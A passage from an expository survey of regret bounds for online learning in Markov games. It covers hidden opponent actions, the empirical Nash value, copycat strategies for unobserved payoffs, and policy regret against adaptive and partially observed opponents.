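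The opponent in this proof needs to remember the learner's actions, but a similar proof works for opponents that use only Markov strategies. Before each episode, the opponent secretly picks one of H such strategies at random and keeps it throughout the episode, so its choice acts as the hidden state. Regret can then grow in proportion to min(K, 2ᴴ)/H, which is at most about 52,000 for H = 20.

### When the learner sees only its own payoffs

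Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, considered a learner who sees the states and its own payoffs but nothing the opponent does. They proved that its external regret can grow at least in proportion to min(√(2ᴴK), K). Their proof also uses a lock, but the opponent scrambles the states in every episode, so the learner can't tell from them whether it is still on the right path. With H = 20, √(2ᴴK) is 1,024√K, which is smaller than K only after about a million episodes.

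Tian and colleagues therefore chose a more modest target, the value of the game. Writing V* for the value of one episode, the regret is now

Σ (V* − V(μₖ, νₖ))

In the game with four actions and a secret combination, the opponent could withhold the reward whatever the learner did, so the value is 0. A learner that never finds the combination has no regret by this measure. A learner that meets the new target is protected against a strong opponent but may fail to exploit a weak one.

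Even this target is difficult to reach without seeing the opponent's actions. The next state depends on both players' actions, so the learner can't work out how the game works, however many episodes it plays. If it can see the actions, it can estimate the effect of each pair. For this case, Tian and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret relative to the value grows like √K.

Their solution for the harder case, V-OL, doesn't try to learn how the game works. For each state and step, it keeps an estimate of how much the learner can still earn from there, and a separate learning rule similar to Exp3 for choosing actions. After each step, it updates the estimate for the state it was in:

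estimate ← (1 − α) × estimate + α × (payoff + estimate for the next state + bonus)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly new results replace old ones. The learning rule for that state uses the payoff plus the estimate for the next state as the result of the action taken there.

With suitable parameters, regret relative to the value grows like K^(2/3). This was the first proof that the regret per episode can shrink to zero in this setting. The bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, so the learner can treat several opponents as one. A method that records the effects of every pair of actions would have to track 100,000 joint actions for five opponents with 10 actions each.

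#### An opponent that isn't always at its best

A learner who aims only for the value may miss easy gains. In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter target, the empirical Nash value. It is the value of a game in which the opponent can use in each state only the mixed actions it used there during the K episodes.

For example, the opponent from earlier plays Rock for half the game and then Paper. Against an opponent limited to these two actions, the learner could guarantee an average of 1/3 by playing Paper with probability 2/3 and Scissors with probability 1/3. The empirical Nash value is therefore 1/3, compared with an ordinary value of 0 and an average of 1/2 for the best fixed action in hindsight. If an opponent never changes its strategy, the empirical Nash value is the most the learner could have earned against it.

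The algorithm restarts its learning rules when the opponent seems to have changed strategy. Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the game, its regret over a million episodes is about 1,000 against an opponent that never changes strategy, and at most about 3,000 against one that changes nine times. It can be about 10,000, or K^(2/3) for K episodes, against an opponent that keeps changing.

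#### From K^(2/3) to √K

In November 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues proved in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* that a learner can always achieve √K regret, which had been an open question. They also use a two-step example to explain why earlier methods fell short.

Suppose the second step yields 1 point in each of the first 990,000 episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. If the learner estimates this step's value by averaging all its past payoffs there, the estimate is still 0.99 at the end. During the last 10,000 episodes, the learning rule for the first step gets credit for about 9,950 points that the learner never receives.

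The learner could forget old results sooner, but its estimates would then rely on fewer observations, and it would have to keep relearning which actions are slightly better. Over K episodes, a learner that uses only the last W episodes loses about W points by adapting slowly and about K/√W points by relearning. When K is a million, the two losses are equal at W = 10,000, where each is about 10,000 points. The researchers proved that one version of the February algorithm can't avoid regret of this size, even if the opponent changes its strategy only once.

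The new algorithm replaces the single set of estimates with a long list of candidate tables. Each table predicts how much the learner can earn from every state onward, and the learner develops a separate strategy for each one. A table's prediction for a state should match the payoff received there plus the prediction for the next state. The algorithm gives less weight to tables whose predictions turn out too high. In each state, the learner mixes the candidates' strategies in proportions that can differ from state to state, chosen to keep the predictions it learns from close to the payoffs it receives.

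The result holds for the stricter empirical Nash value, and even if the opponent sees the learner's strategy for each episode before choosing its own, as long as it doesn't see the actions drawn from the learner's strategy before then. No algorithm can improve on √K by more than logarithmic factors.

But the algorithm isn't practical. In a game with five steps, two states at each step and a million episodes, the list could have up to about 10⁶⁷ tables. It's still unknown whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate.

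#### When the opponent can see the current action

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, had already found an algorithm with √K regret against an opponent that can respond to the learner's current action. This opponent has more information, but the regret is measured against a lower target, the value of a game in which the opponent moves second and sees the learner's action.

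In matching pennies, that value is −1 a round, compared with 0 when both actions are hidden. A learner could lose every round and still have no regret relative to −1. A √K guarantee for the lower target therefore does not imply one for the ordinary value, as both 2026 papers point out.

### Seeing actions but not payoffs

In another setting, the learner sees the opponent's actions but neither player's payoffs. For example, a new company can copy an established rival's advertising without knowing whether it works. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2026) proves that if the game is zero-sum and symmetric, such a learner can still come close to the game's value, which is 0. Symmetric here means that, in every state, the players would swap payoffs if they swapped actions.

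The method extends the "copycat" strategy, which Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz introduced in 2010 for games without states. The learner tries to make each pair of actions happen equally often both ways round, so that the payoffs cancel. Suppose the learner in a game of rock-paper-scissors has played Rock against Paper three times and Paper against Rock once. It needs two more rounds of Paper against Rock, but it can't control what the opponent plays.

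The learner therefore invents a game with these imbalances as payoffs. Paper against Rock is worth 2, Rock against Paper is worth −2, and every other pair of actions is worth 0. This game is also symmetric, so the learner has a mixed action that averages at least 0 whatever the opponent does. If it uses this mixed action and updates the imbalances after every round, the sum of their squares grows by at most 2 a round on average. After 10,000 rounds, its total payoff will be within about 212 points of 0 on average, even though it never learns which action beats which.

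In a Markov game, the learner keeps separate counts for each state and ignores how the state changes. The opponent can't gain much by steering the game toward a particular state, because the learner is copying it there too. With n actions and S states, the expected total payoff over K episodes differs from 0 by at most a constant multiple of n√(KSH). Ablin and Cohen also proved that no method can do better in general.

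Copying an opponent limits how much a learner can win as well as how much it can lose, even when the opponent is weak. No learner could reliably exploit an opponent without seeing payoffs. If the opponent always plays Rock, for example, the learner can't tell whether Paper or Scissors wins.

The table compares these results, leaving out logarithms and most factors that depend on the size of the game. In every row, the learner also sees the states:

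| What the learner sees | Regret relative to the best Markov strategy | Regret relative to the game's value |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's strategy after each episode | √K | √K |
| The opponent's actions and its own payoffs | At least min(K, 2ᴴ) | √K |
| Its own payoffs only | At least min(K, √(2ᴴK)) | √K |
| The opponent's actions only, in a symmetric game | K | √K |

### Opponents that respond to the learner's strategy

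In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) studied policy regret instead of external regret, which is a poor measure against an opponent that reacts to the learner.

The opponent chooses its strategy for each episode after seeing every strategy the learner has used so far, including the one for the current episode. It can respond to the learner's current strategy but not to its current action, like an attacker who knows how often the police guard each terminal but not where they are today. If the opponent always plays the best response for its own payoff, policy regret compares the learner's payoff with what it would have got from the best strategy it could have committed to. In a zero-sum game where the learner can use mixed actions, that commitment gives the learner the value of the game.

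The difference between a strategy and an action disappears if the learner doesn't randomize, as with the pair-counting predictor. Nguyen-Tang and Arora state their main positive results for deterministic strategies. In matching pennies, a learner restricted to these would always lose to a best response, and policy regret would compare its payoff with −1. They note that the results extend to other lists of strategies, and a list that included tossing a fair coin would raise the −1 to 0.

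#### Three obstacles

With A actions for the learner and S states, policy regret can grow at the following rates, even though the learner sees the opponent's actions:

| Opponent | Growth of policy regret |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | K |
| Limited memory, but its way of responding can change | At least √(K(SA/L)ᴸ), with L different strategies |
| Limited memory and a fixed way of responding | At least min(K, Aˢᴴ) |

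The first result is the Markov-game version of an opponent that punishes one first action forever.

In the second, the opponent can ignore the learner and follow a list of strategies set in advance. Policy regret then equals external regret, and the proof uses the same idea as in the case where the opponent secretly picks a strategy before each episode. With 20 opposing strategies, 20 states and 2 actions, the bound is √(2²⁰K), or about 1,000√K.

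The third opponent always responds to the same strategy in the same way, but it rewards only one secret strategy and treats all the others alike. A strategy that differs from the secret one in a single state at a single step earns nothing. With 2 actions, 2 states and 10 steps, the learner may have to try about a million strategies.

Revealing the opponent's strategy after each episode doesn't help here, although it was enough to keep external regret low. The learner sees how the opponent responded to the strategy it used, but not how the opponent would have responded to a different one.

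#### Similar responses to similar strategies

Learning becomes possible if the opponent is *consistent*. If two of the learner's strategies do the same thing in a given state at a given step, a consistent opponent must also respond to them in the same way there, whatever the strategies do elsewhere. (If it remembers several episodes, this applies to the whole sequence of strategies it remembers.)

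When the opponent responds only to the current strategy, the learner no longer has to test every complete strategy. In the example with 2 actions, 2 states and 10 steps, it has to learn only 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 responses, instead of about a million. It can combine these responses to predict the opponent's response to strategies it has never tried. For a consistent opponent with limited memory and a fixed way of responding, Nguyen-Tang and Arora give algorithms whose policy regret grows like √K.

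They argue that the condition is natural for opponents who pursue their own interests, because responding arbitrarily wouldn't help them. But an opponent who plans ahead can easily violate it. Suppose the opponent chooses which of two rooms the players will enter, and the learner's strategy is weak in the left room, so the opponent chooses that one. If the learner improves its strategy there, the opponent may switch to the right room, even though the learner's behavior at the first step hasn't changed. A best response often depends on what the learner will do later, so a fully rational opponent may not be consistent.

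The algorithm for opponents that remember only the learner's current strategy can change strategies freely. It estimates the most each strategy could plausibly earn, given what it has seen, and plays the one with the highest estimate. Against an opponent that remembers the learner's last m strategies, including the current one, the learner again has to repeat each strategy for a block of episodes. It ignores the first m − 1 episodes of each block and uses the rest to gradually rule out strategies that appear to be worse.

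The second method's guarantee is weaker when some states are hard to reach. If the smallest positive chance of reaching a state and taking a particular action there is d, its regret bound includes a factor of √(1/d), which is 10 when d is 1%. Nguyen-Tang and Arora don't know whether this factor is necessary. Both methods require searching through all the learner's strategies, which is impractical except in very small games.

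These opponents remember the past, yet the regret grows like √K rather than T^(2/3). The latter is the best possible rate for a learner that sees only its own payoffs and faces an adversary with memory. But these opponents respond in a fixed way, so the payoffs don't drift as they do in the case that forces T^(2/3). The learner can therefore test one strategy for a long time, then another, and still compare them fairly.

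#### When the state is partly hidden

So far, both players have seen the state. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, each player sees only a signal that depends on the state, and the two players' signals may differ. Raman Arora proved that policy regret can still grow like √K if the opponent has limited memory and a fixed way of responding, and two further conditions hold.

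The first condition is that small changes in the learner's strategy lead to small changes in the opponent's response. Because the opponent can't see exactly what situation the learner is in, two strategies count as similar if, given the opponent's own observations and actions, they make the learner about equally likely to take each action at the current step. Consistency applied only to strategies that matched exactly in some state, so it didn't limit how differently the opponent could respond to a 50–50 mix and a 51–49 mix. The new condition covers such cases, but it also rules out many opponents that plan ahead, because similarity depends only on what the learner is about to do now.

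The second condition requires the learner's signals to be informative. If two possible descriptions of how the game works differ in a way that matters, the difference must show up in the learner's observations within a fixed number of steps. This rules out games like the original lock problem, in which the good and bad states look the same until the end.

The learner plays one strategy throughout each stretch of episodes, and the maximum length doubles with each new stretch. It chooses the strategy that would earn the most under the most favorable explanation of its data so far. If new data contradict that explanation, it ends the stretch early. Arora proved that this early stop is necessary for the guarantee. Without it, the learner could spend a long stretch playing a strategy it already has reason to reject.

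The √K rate is the best possible, even if the state is fully visible and the opponent never changes its strategy. But the guarantee also depends on how complicated the possible games and opponents are. An opponent with a secret combination can use the same strategy in every episode of a game whose state is fully visible, and the learner still has to find the combination. If every combination is possible, the measure of complexity in the bound must therefore grow exponentially with the length of an episode.
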